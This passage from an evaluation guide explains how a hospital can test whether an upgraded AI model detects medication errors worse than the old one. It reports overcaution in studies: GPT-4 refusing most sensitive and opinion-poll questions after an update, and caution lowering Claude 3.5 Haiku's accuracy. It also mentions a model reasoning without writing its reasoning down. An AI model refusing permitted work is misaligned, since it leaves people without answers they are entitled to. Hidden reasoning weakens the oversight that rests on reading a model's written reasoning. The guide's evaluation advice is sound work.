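| Old version and drop-in | The model | What happens if we change only the model's name? |
| Drop-in and tuned | The prompt | How much does a new prompt help? |
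| Old version and tuned | Both | Can the new version give us a better detector than the one we have? |

Providers recommend both of the new arms. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* advises running existing prompts unchanged first, to get a baseline. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), tells developers to treat the model as a new family to tune for and to start from the smallest prompt that does the job. Without the drop-in arm, a deployer that rewrote its prompt couldn't tell whether the new model or the new prompt changed the results.

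It is hard to predict how much tuning will help. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe upgrades at their company, Tursio, whose software turns questions into database queries. With the old prompts, GPT-4-32k passed all of the company's tests, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Some of GPT-4.5-preview's replies came in a format that broke the parser. After the team rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. That result slightly overstates how well the new prompts work, because Tursio revises prompts until the tests pass. It doesn't show how they would handle other questions.

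In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report less success. Their company, Verint, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff. They tried rewriting the prompt for one candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools. No new prompt clearly beat the old one overall. Two of the automatic prompts raised correctness by about 7 and 8 points on the company's own questions, but neither did so on a public test set.

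The hospital should therefore tune the prompt on separate letters and use the test letters only for the final comparison. Saha and Edgcomb kept 100 synthetic notes for prompt writing and 200 others for evaluation. If the tuned prompt does much better on the tuning letters than on the test letters, it probably fits the tuning letters too closely. When editing the prompt, the hospital can follow OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* by removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests after each change.

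If the tuned arm beats the old version, the gain may come from the prompt. A fourth arm, with the old version running the new prompt, would show whether the hospital could get the same gain without upgrading. Often it couldn't, because prompts tuned for one model may not help another. When *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gave prompts tuned for each of 11 models to the others, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with the receiving model's own baseline. But the fourth arm takes little work to run while the old version is still available.

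The amount of reasoning a model does can determine the result of the comparison. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 a drop-in upgrade for Opus 4.8, but according to its *Migration guide*, if a request doesn't mention reasoning, Opus 4.8 answers without it and Opus 5 reasons first. A hospital that changed only the model name in such a request would be comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't.

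Setting the effort explicitly in every arm is safer. For a move to GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises starting at the current level and then trying one level lower. The same label can still mean different amounts of reasoning in different versions. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and it recommends testing the levels again. The hospital should use the tuning letters to choose the level. If it tried five levels on the test letters and kept the best, the new version would have five chances to score well by luck.

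Saha and Edgcomb found that Llama 3.3 detected self-harm in synthetic notes better than Llama 3.2. But they compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, so we can't separate the effect of the newer release from the effect of size. A hospital that plans to move to a newer but smaller model should also test the direct successor of its current one. If only the smaller model misses more errors than the current model, the hospital can pay for the larger one instead of giving up the upgrade.

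### Step 5: Repeat each arm

A model version's score varies from run to run, sometimes widely, as GPT-5.5's did on the space station requirements. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. Anthropic notes that this setting never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models.

Xu and Wu measured how misleading a single run can be. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate had dropped by at least 20 points and chance was an unlikely explanation. They found 202 of these reliable regressions across all the upgrades. They then picked one run per model at random for each question. In these single runs, 175 answers changed from right to wrong, but only 87 of those changes were among the 202 reliable regressions. Eight were on questions where the newer model had reliably improved.

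Few deployers have the resources for 50 runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 exam questions ten times each on small Llama and Qwen models and estimated that three runs would measure each question's success rate quite reliably. Three is a reasonable minimum for a hospital, with more runs for the severe cases. Results from larger models on other tasks may vary more between runs.

The hospital should alternate between runs of the old and new versions over the same days, so that a temporary fault at the provider doesn't affect only one of them. If repeated runs of the old version differ from each other about as often as they differ from runs of the new one, the individual changes may be mostly noise. Repeating runs doesn't make up for having too few cases, though. The next section explains how to allow for both the variation between runs and the small number of cases.

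### Step 6: Count refusals and failures as outcomes

For each case, the hospital should record whether the detector flagged it, cleared it, refused, returned an empty or cut-off reply, or returned something the parser couldn't read. It must decide how to score each of these outcomes before the test starts. Leaving out the failures would inflate the score of a version that refuses difficult cases. Software reviewers have particular reason to check for refusals, because OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6's misuse filters can block legitimate work such as defensive security testing.

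Failures by the old version can also distort the comparison. Yu and colleagues found that early Llama models often gave no valid grade under the rubric prompt. Those models gave few correct grades that their successors could get wrong, so the upgrades seemed to cause few regressions.

It helps to score each reply twice, once by the live parser's rules and once allowing small deviations in format. On a test of following instructions, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict format rules, but the gap was 0.04 points when they allowed small deviations. A hospital with that result should check its parser or its format instructions before it blames the model's judgement. Lenient scoring must allow only differences in format. Saha and Edgcomb, for example, accept changes to spacing and capital letters but not changes to an answer's meaning.

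Some failures rule a model out, but others are simple to fix. Casey and colleagues dropped both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models because they couldn't reliably produce the required format. A few examples in the prompt solved a similar problem with Qwen3-32B, which the company eventually chose as its main replacement.

Developers can have Claude Opus 5 automatically pass refused cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If this fallback is on during a comparison of the two models, some of the answers attributed to Opus 5 would come from Opus 4.8, so the test log should record which model answered each case.

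### Step 7: Keep the grader fixed

A program can grade a detector that answers only FLAG or OK by comparing its answers with the labels. If the detector describes the errors it finds, a person or, often, another model has to judge whether each description is right. A model grader's snapshot, prompt and settings must stay the same for all arms. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier case in which an update to a commercial toxicity-scoring service changed past results and even the ranking of the models it had scored.

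A grader can be inaccurate even if it stays the same for both versions. Casey and colleagues had three people judge a sample of answers without seeing the automatic scores, then compared five graders with those judgments. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted about 91% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. The team included these error rates in its comparison. It also dropped one test set because the sample had too few wrong answers to estimate how often a grader would accept them. For a safety detector, the checked sample should include plenty of missed errors from both versions, since a grader might wrongly accept more answers written in one version's style.

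If the provider retires the grader, the hospital can use a new one to regrade the saved replies from both versions. It shouldn't compare the versions using scores from different graders.

### Step 8: Run the new version silently on live cases

The test letters may differ from the ones that arrive next week. The hospital might have introduced a new letter template, or the new version might time out when hundreds of letters arrive at once. A silent run can reveal such problems. Each live letter goes to both versions. The pharmacists receive only the old version's flags, and the software stores the new version's answers.

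The hospital can begin by comparing how often the new version flags live letters with how often it flagged test letters. In the earlier example, it flagged 59 of 1,000 test letters. If it flags 150 of 1,000 live letters, either the test letters were unlike the live ones or the test and live systems differ. The hospital should also compare the rates of refusals, unreadable replies and delays.

Experts should then review the letters on which the versions disagree to see which version catches more errors. They should also review a random sample of the letters that both versions passed as clean, because errors that both missed won't appear among the disagreements. When only the new version flags a letter, a pharmacist should look at it the same day, even if that interferes with the experiment, because the letter may contain a real overdose.

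A silent run works less well when the model talks to people or takes actions. A crisis line can check whether the new version would have alerted its staff, but not how the caller would have answered the new version's replies. An agent that changes files must be tested on a copy of the system. In these cases the organization will learn some things only from a small, closely watched release.

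## How to read the paired results

After the runs, the hospital has two answers for every test letter, one from each version. Suppose that 200 of the letters contain a known medication error. The old version flags 170 of them and the new one flags 172, so sensitivity rises from 85% to 86%. Sorting the letters by both answers gives this table:

| | New version flags | New version misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
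| Old version flags | 152 | 18 | 170 |
| Old version misses | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The totals differ by two letters, but the upgrade changed the result for 38 letters. The totals would have been the same if the new version had lost no letters and gained two, or lost 28 and gained 30. Only the letter-by-letter comparison shows which case occurred.

### Negative and positive flips

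The 18 lost letters are negative flips, and the 20 gained letters are positive flips. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

negative flip rate = negative flips / cases the old version got right = 18 / 170 = 10.6%

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of negative flips for image classifiers, and Xie and colleagues applied it to language models in 2021. Yan's team divided the number of negative flips by the number of all cases, which here gives 18/200, or 9.0%. The choice of denominator matters more when the old version is often wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Jia Sheng and Yiwei Lu counted 365 negative flips among 3,000 exam questions when they moved from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. That is 12% of all the questions, but 29%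 of those the old model had answered correctly.

Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on the same exam but got 25% of the questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly wrong. Gemma 1.1 probably guessed some of those answers, since it got only 29% of the whole exam right. A detector that can only answer FLAG or OK will also be right by luck sometimes.

The table also shows that if the hospital returned to the old version, it would catch 18 errors that the new version misses but no longer catch 20 that the new version finds. Yu and colleagues found that undoing a successful upgrade can cause considerably more regressions than the upgrade did.

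The hospital should make a second table for the letters without errors, where a negative flip is a new false alarm.

### McNemar's test

If the two versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test checks whether the split between losses and gains is too uneven for that. It ignores the 162 letters on which the versions agree:

χ² = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (18 − 20)² / 38 = 0.11

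This gives a p value of about 0.75, so the test gives no evidence of a difference. But it would have missed a fairly serious loss. With 38 flips, p drops below 0.05 only when the split reaches 26 lost and 12 gained, a seven-point fall in sensitivity.

Statistics software offers several forms of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the "exact" form because it is too cautious and misses real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" form. For the hospital's letters, the mid-p form gives p = 0.75 and the exact form gives 0.87. The choice can matter a lot when there are few cases. In their example of 21 children tested before and after a transplant, the exact form gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p form gives 0.039. A hospital with only 20 or 30 severe errors in its test set could see a similar gap.

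The split between losses and gains is better evidence of a decline than the number of flips. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to check whether methods for making a model more efficient had made it worse. The researchers tested two lower-precision versions of a small Llama model on about 25,000 questions. Each version's results differed from the original model's on about 9% of the questions. Losses and gains were almost equal in one version, but in the other, losses outnumbered gains and accuracy fell by 0.8 points (p < 0.0001).

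### An interval for the change in sensitivity

The hospital can use a confidence interval, but not a p value, to see how much worse the new version could be. The calculation is short and starts with scoring each letter +1 if the new version gained it, −1 if the new version lost it and 0 if nothing changed.

1. The average score is the change in sensitivity: (20 − 18) / 200 = 0.01, or one point.
2. The average squared score is the share of letters that flipped: 38 / 200 = 0.19.
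3. The variance is the second figure minus the square of the first: 0.19 − 0.01² = 0.1899.
4. The standard error is √(0.1899 / 200) = 0.0308.
5. The 95% interval is 0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.0308, or −5.0 to +7.0 points.

So the new version could plausibly be anywhere from five points worse to seven points better. If the hospital treated the results as coming from two separate sets of letters, the interval would be slightly wider, −5.9 to +7.9. Pairing narrows the interval more when the versions rarely disagree. For a model with about 50% accuracy and 10% flips, Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

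This formula, known as the Wald interval, performs poorly in small samples. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Gülhan, 2016) lists it among more than a dozen methods. One of the others, Tango's method, gives −5.2 to +7.2 here, so the choice between the two makes little difference with 200 letters.

### Testing that the new version is not much worse

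A p-value of 0.75 does not show that the two versions are equally safe. A small test can easily miss a real difference, so a hospital that tested only ten letters would almost always find "no significant difference". Mistaking such a result for evidence of equivalence is common in medicine too. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies that investigated or concluded equivalence, of which 59 claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant.

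No finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal, but a non-inferiority test can provide evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes the margin as the largest difference that would still be acceptable. The hospital has to set the margin before seeing any results. A margin of five percentage points means accepting up to 50 more missed errors for every 1,000 faulty letters, so the choice depends on how much harm a missed error could do.

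The new version passes if the whole interval lies above −5 points. The interval's lower limit is −5.04, so the new version narrowly fails. This result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the new version is worse, because the interval also includes zero and several points of improvement.

The outcome also depends on the confidence level. With a 90% interval, the lower limit would be −4.1 and the new version would pass. A version that is exactly five points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing with a 95% interval and a 5% chance with a 90% interval. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer*, a plan for a trial comparing two ways of finding the disease, uses 2.5% and cites the European Medicines Agency's advice. The hospital should also choose the confidence level in advance, because otherwise it could easily choose the one that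 gives the answer it wants.

A version can also be worse than the original by a statistically significant amount and still pass. The Llama version that lost 0.8 points was almost certainly worse, but by no more than about 1.2 points, which is well within a five-point margin.

A five-point margin is useful only if the test errors are about as hard to catch as those that occur in practice. Suppose the hospital added 1,800 obvious errors that both versions catch. The flips would stay at 18 and 20, and McNemar's test would give the same result. But the interval would shrink to between −0.5 and +0.7 points, and the new version would easily pass.

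The hospital will usually want the new version to pass on both sensitivity and false alarms, so it should require each test to succeed at the full confidence level. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, use a looser rule, in which the two error rates multiply to 5%, so each is about 22%. This limits the chance of passing a version that is too weak on both measures to about 5%. But a version with unacceptable sensitivity and far fewer false alarms could pass about 22% of the time. In their example, which has 11 patients with cancer and 25 without, they use two of their methods to conclude that one scan is no more than one point worse than another on both measures.

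Repeated upgrades can also lower sensitivity gradually, a risk medical researchers call "biocreep". With enough test cases, four successive versions could all pass even if each was three points worse than the one before, leaving sensitivity 12 points lower than at the start. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated updates to medical software and found that such declines occurred regularly under approval policies that didn't control the error rate. The hospital can guard against this by also comparing each new version with the first version's saved replies, or by setting a fixed minimum sensitivity.

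### How many known problems the test needs

With 200 letters and this rate of disagreement, even an equally good version would have only about a 37% chance of passing the five-point test. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which they call 80% power.

If the versions are equally good, the expected change is zero and the standard error is √(disagreement rate / number of problems). The new version has an 80% chance of passing when the margin is 2.80 standard errors wide. Of these, 1.96 come from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% power. Solving for the number of problems gives:

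number of problems = 2.80² × disagreement rate / margin² = 7.85 × 0.19 / 0.05² ≈ 600

| Disagreement rate | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 1,960 |
| 19% | 600 | 1,660 | 3,730 |

The ultrasound trial planned for 350 patients with a five-point margin, 10% disagreement and 80% power. The formula gives 310 for the same inputs, so the hospital should treat the formula's figures as slightly low. The hospital also needs more cases if the new version is a little worse. At 19% disagreement, it would need about 930 problems to give a version that was one point worse the same chance of passing.

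Many hospitals won't have 600 known medication errors. They could pool cases with other hospitals, provided the letters are similar, or accept a wider margin if they can justify it. Otherwise they should report the interval and treat the result as inconclusive.

### When the new version misses nothing

If the test set includes 60 tenfold overdoses and the new version catches them all, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, the chance of no misses in 60 cases would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

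The rule of three gives a quick upper limit for these situations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30:

upper 95% limit = 3 / number of cases = 3 / 60 = 5%

The hospital would need 300 overdose cases without a miss to bring the limit down to 1%. The rule also works only if the 60 cases are typical. If most are obvious, the miss rate on subtle overdoses could be much higher.

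### Real flips and run-to-run variation

Some of the 38 flips might have happened without an upgrade. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice at temperature zero, 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing the hardware or the software that served the model raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%.

The hospital's repeated runs of the old version show how much that version's results vary from run to run. If two runs disagree on eight of the 200 letters, perhaps eight of the 38 flips are noise, about four in each direction, assuming the new version varies about as much as the old one.

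Rerunning only the 18 lost letters would favour the new version, as would rechecking only its errors. A fair rerun also includes the gained letters.

Like Xu and Wu, Cacioli found that comparing single runs produces false alarms and misses real changes. Of the 329 questions that flipped between single runs of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten runs of each model. Of the 425 questions that did change reliably, 179 (42%) had not flipped. If a model's success rate on a letter falls from ten in ten to six in ten, for example, a single run will usually still succeed and so miss the drop.

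To decide which changes were reliable, Cacioli adapted a measure from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index:

index = (new success rate − old success rate) / standard error of the difference

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli used the same standard error for every question in a pair of models, which is too lenient for borderline questions. In the comparison of Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, a change of two answers in ten counted as reliable. But if both versions get a question right half the time, chance alone will produce a gap at least that large in about half of all comparisons. Some of the reliable changes are therefore probably noise, although 84% of those between the Qwen models were at least four answers in ten.

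With three runs per version, the hospital can calculate each letter's catch rate for each version, subtract the old rate from the new one, and calculate the interval from the 200 differences. Treating the 600 answers per version as 600 separate letters would make the interval too narrow, because asking about one letter three times reveals little about other letters. Repeated runs can still reduce the number of letters needed. If averaging out the noise has the same effect as cutting disagreement from 19% to 15%, the five-point test needs about 470 letters instead of 600.

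### Weighting flips by severity

So far, every lost letter has counted the same, whether it contained a fatal overdose or a missing stop date for a vitamin. Before the test, the hospital's experts could grade each error and give each grade a weight. The flips might then look like this:

| Possible harm | Weight | Lost | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death or lasting injury | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Longer hospital stay | 3 | 7 | 6 |
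| Minor or none | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The new version still catches two more errors overall, but it is worse by this measure because its losses now add up to 86 and its gains to 50.

McNemar's test doesn't handle weights. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The hospital would randomly swap the old and new results for each letter, recalculate the weighted total and repeat this thousands of times. A net loss of 36 or more would appear in about one in eight of these shuffles, so the weighted loss could easily be chance.

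The result depends on the weights, and a few severe cases can dominate it, so the hospital should also report the unweighted counts. Experts should read the six severe errors that the old version caught and the new one missed. If all six involve the same drug, the hospital has good reason to test more letters about that drug before upgrading.

### Reading results for many subgroups

Cacioli used 500 exam questions from each of four subjects. Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 in every subject except law. In both comparisons, the differences between subjects were larger than chance would explain.

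A hospital will usually have much smaller groups, and the more of them it checks, the more likely it is to find an alarming result by chance. Suppose it sorts its 200 errors into eight types. Six types have five flips each and two have four. For errors in children's doses, all five flips are losses. This is weaker evidence than it may seem. If gains and losses were equally likely, a given group of five flips would be all losses only 3% of the time, but at least one of the six groups would be all losses about 17% of the time.

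Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test allows for this. It finds the group with the most striking loss, then repeatedly replaces the flips in every group with simulated fair coin tosses and counts how often the worst simulated group looks at least as bad. They also describe a pooled test that combines all the flips and works better when a decline is spread across many groups.

A 17% result isn't enough to conclude that the new version is worse at children's doses, but it is a reason to collect new letters of that type and test them separately. The new test should leave out the original five losses, because they are the reason for running it. If the hospital is already concerned about children's doses, it should name that group in advance and include enough cases to test it on its own, rather than as one of eight groups.

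### Predicting which cases will flip

If the deployer knew which live letters a new version was likely to get wrong, experts could check those first, or the deployer could send them back to the old version. An August 2026 study by Sheng and Lu found no signal that could predict such errors dependably for every upgrade. The study tested six upgrades of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 to 3.1 and Gemma 1.1 to 2, on six benchmarks of exam questions, mathematics and programming.

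The researchers measured each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen case that hadn't flipped. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They started with the new model's confidence in its answer and checked whether other signals improved the prediction. One of these was likelihood drift, the difference between the probabilities the two versions give to the same text.

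On the larger set of exam questions, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 across the five main upgrades, and most other signals added little. (The researchers treated the sixth upgrade, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the jump was so large.) Likelihood drift helped more often on difficult mathematics and programming, but not reliably. On one programming benchmark, it raised the score by 0.22 for the Gemma upgrade and lowered it by 0.11 for a Mistral upgrade. These figures are very uncertain because that benchmark had only 10 to 17 negative flips per upgrade. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

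The good results on exam questions also depend on knowing which answers the old model got right, and a hospital doesn't know this for live letters. When the researchers included all the questions, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63. The old model's low confidence, a sign of a difficult case, wasn't a dependable guide either. It predicted flips fairly well on the exam questions, at 0.74 to 0.84, but scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on the same programming benchmark.

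None of the six benchmarks was a safety task, and larger models might behave differently. Many of the signals also require access to a model's internal workings, which companies that rent out their models don't provide. A hospital that runs both versions can at least see where their answers differ, but it still needs an expert to decide which answer is right.

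## Why an upgrade can lower performance on one task

If the new version misses more medication errors than the old one, the hospital needs to know why before it can choose a remedy. Comparing the two versions' answers shows which letters they handled differently, but not why. Reading the new version's written reasoning can help, though less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The hospital therefore has to work out how each possible cause would affect its results, and test for that effect.

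### A stricter threshold

In the first hospital example, the old version caught 45 of 50 errors and raised 95 false alarms on 950 clean letters. The new version caught 40 errors and raised 19 false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence, can show whether the new version became worse at recognising errors or just needs stronger evidence before flagging them.

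The theory models the detector as giving each letter an evidence score and flagging those that score above a threshold. The scores of clean letters form a bell curve, and those of faulty letters form a second one centred at a higher score. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the detector tells faulty letters from clean ones. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between the centres is called c. When c is positive, the threshold is above the midpoint and the detector tends to flag fewer letters.

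d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z(sensitivity) | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.28 | −2.05 |
| d′ | 2.56 | 2.90 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.61 |

By this calculation, the new version tells the letters apart better, but it misses twice as many errors because its threshold for flagging one is higher. If the hospital could lower the threshold until the false alarm rate was back at 10%, z(sensitivity) would be 2.90 − 1.28 = 1.62. That corresponds to a sensitivity of about 95%, or 47 of the 50 errors.

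With only 50 errors, the gap between 2.56 and 2.90 is about as large as its standard error, so the new version may not be better. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions in 168,000 trials and found unequal widths in all of them, with ratios mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. If the curve for faulty letters were wider than the curve for clean ones by similar ratios, the new version would catch only 89% to 93% of errors at the old false alarm rate, and at 89% it would be no better than the old version. Medication letters may well have a different ratio, which the hospital can't calculate from one pair of rates.

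A shifted threshold raises or lowers sensitivity and the false alarm rate together, without changing how the model ranks the letters. For models used as graders, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes this kind of change from a change in ranking. In an "origin" change, every score moves by the same amount on an underlying scale, so the order stays the same and recalibration can recover the scores. In an "order" change, the new version weighs the criteria differently and some pairs of items swap places. The hospital can find out which has happened by asking both versions for a score instead of a verdict and comparing their sensitivity at the same false alarm rate.

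This test needs an adjustable score, which may not be available. If the model returns no log probabilities, a confidence rating stated in words is a rougher substitute, but it can reveal ability that the model's verdicts don't show. In a pilot for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any of the five prompts. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing.

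### The prime-number dispute

The best-known dispute over whether a model had become worse concerned GPT-4's performance on 500 prime numbers, and it was partly about thresholds. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4's score fell sharply between March and June 2023, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested whether only GPT-4's default answer had changed. They ran the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They considered all four model versions equally bad at the task. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires mostly in its long initial training, from its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change cheaply and often. They found no evidence in the study that GPT-4 had lost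 capability.

The Stanford and Berkeley team then revised the test. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, added 500 composite numbers, and the fall in GPT-4's accuracy shrank from 95 points to 33. The table combines the new accuracy figures with the original results on primes, from which the rates for composites follow:

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
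| --- | --- | --- |
| Primes called prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites called prime | 29.6% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |

On these figures the March version did far better than guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The difference could come from the composites each team used. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, to exclude composites that are easy to recognize. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. The March version rejected 70% of Chen and colleagues' composites, so it could have identified nearly all of those from the last digit alone. Its written reasoning is consistent with this. It rejected 16450 for being even, but wrongly stated that 3 was not a factor of 4323.

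The June version answered "prime" only about 13 times in 1,000. That is too few to estimate how well it could still tell primes from composites, so the revised test leaves open whether it had lost that ability. The model had, however, stopped reasoning step by step. The prompt still asked it to, but GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Most of the 33-point fall therefore happened because the instruction no longer worked.

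### Prompts fitted to the old version

Because developers usually revise a prompt until it works with the model they have, an unchanged prompt favours the old version in any comparison.

A second test by Chen and colleagues isolates this cause better than the prime numbers do. They asked how many "happy" numbers lay in a short interval. (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.) They ran each version with and without the instruction to think step by step:

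| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, with the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4, without it | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5, with the instruction | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-3.5, without it | 32.2% | 27.6% |

A developer would have seen GPT-4's performance fall sharply if they tested it only with the instruction, but rise slightly if they tested it only without. The instruction raised GPT-4's score by 57 points in March and by 3 in June. It lowered GPT-3.5's score slightly in March and raised it by 21 points in June. This evidence is experimental because the researchers changed only the instruction, but the models are long out of date.

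If the prompt is causing the drop in performance, the size of the drop should depend heavily on the wording. The hospital can check by running both versions with the old prompt and with a bare one that gives only the task and the output format. If the new version does better with the bare prompt, some line in the old prompt is lowering its performance, as "be conservative" did for reviewers who moved to Claude Opus 4.8. If the new version is worse with every reasonable prompt, the cause is something other than the prompt.

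### Post-training that changes refusals and caution

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text (pre-training). They then train it to imitate example dialogues and reward it for replies that people or other models prefer (post-training). Post-training largely determines how readily a model refuses requests, how cautious it is and how literally it takes instructions, and a provider can redo it for every release.

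Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March 2023 but only 5% in June. The share of opinion-poll questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1% over the same period. GPT-3.5 became slightly more willing to answer both kinds. OpenAI probably wanted GPT-4 to answer fewer sensitive questions, but a researcher using it to simulate survey respondents would have lost most of the data.

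Caution can make a model give a wrong answer that looks normal, which is harder to count than an open refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions with two possible answers. When researchers added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Patterns of activity that respond to harm interacted with one linked to refusal and drew the model's attention away from the correct option. When the researchers suppressed that one refusal pattern, accuracy rose to 93%.

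This experiment shows the cause directly, because the researchers intervened on the mechanism and the answers recovered. But it involved one older model, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary. The researchers also didn't ask the model to detect anything, so it is only a conjecture that a new version with stronger caution would overlook a software flaw because the surrounding code looks like an attack.

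A deployer can easily test the conjecture that caution causes the losses. If it does, the losses should be concentrated in the most alarming material and shrink when the alarming context is removed. For example, a security team could put a flaw that the new version missed into an ordinary accounting program and see whether the new version finds it there.

Post-training can also change how well a model uses information already present in its internal activity. Laubrock compared six open models before and after post-training, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from that activity. The models had to say whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training lowered the d′ of those answers by 0.34 on average. Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, judging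 whether statements containing a negation were true. The probes were almost perfect throughout, and post-training fixed the answers of several models that had done poorly before it.

The study compares stages of training within one release, so it can't show how often upgrades have this effect. It does show that d′ can fall even when a model still registers the relevant information. Most deployers can't run a probe on a rented model, but they can ask a narrower question about each missed case, such as "What dose does the letter give, and what is the usual maximum?" If the new version answers correctly and still writes "OK", it has the information but isn't using it.

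### Forgetting and trade-offs in training

Further training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and many experiments have produced it by training a model on one narrow task after another. Commercial developers don't usually train models that way, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) looked at models that people actually use. It compared nearly 30 of them with their own earlier stages on 12 public benchmarks and counted the negative flips.

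Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. Training models to follow instructions caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training them to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic, with larger losses on culture. One specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, forgot a lot in many areas. If medication checking followed this pattern, a new version might get better at calculating doses per kilogram but lose some facts about rarely used drugs.

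Lucky guesses exaggerate both losses and gains, and Harmon and colleagues estimate how much. For questions with k possible answers:

losses expected from luck = (share wrong before / (k − 1)) × share wrong after

Suppose the old version gets 80% of a set of two-answer questions right and the new one gets 70%. Luck alone would turn 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of all the answers from right to wrong. This figure is only a rough guide for the hospital, because the formula assumes that a model picks each option equally often when it guesses. A detector that mostly reads clean letters probably leans towards OK.

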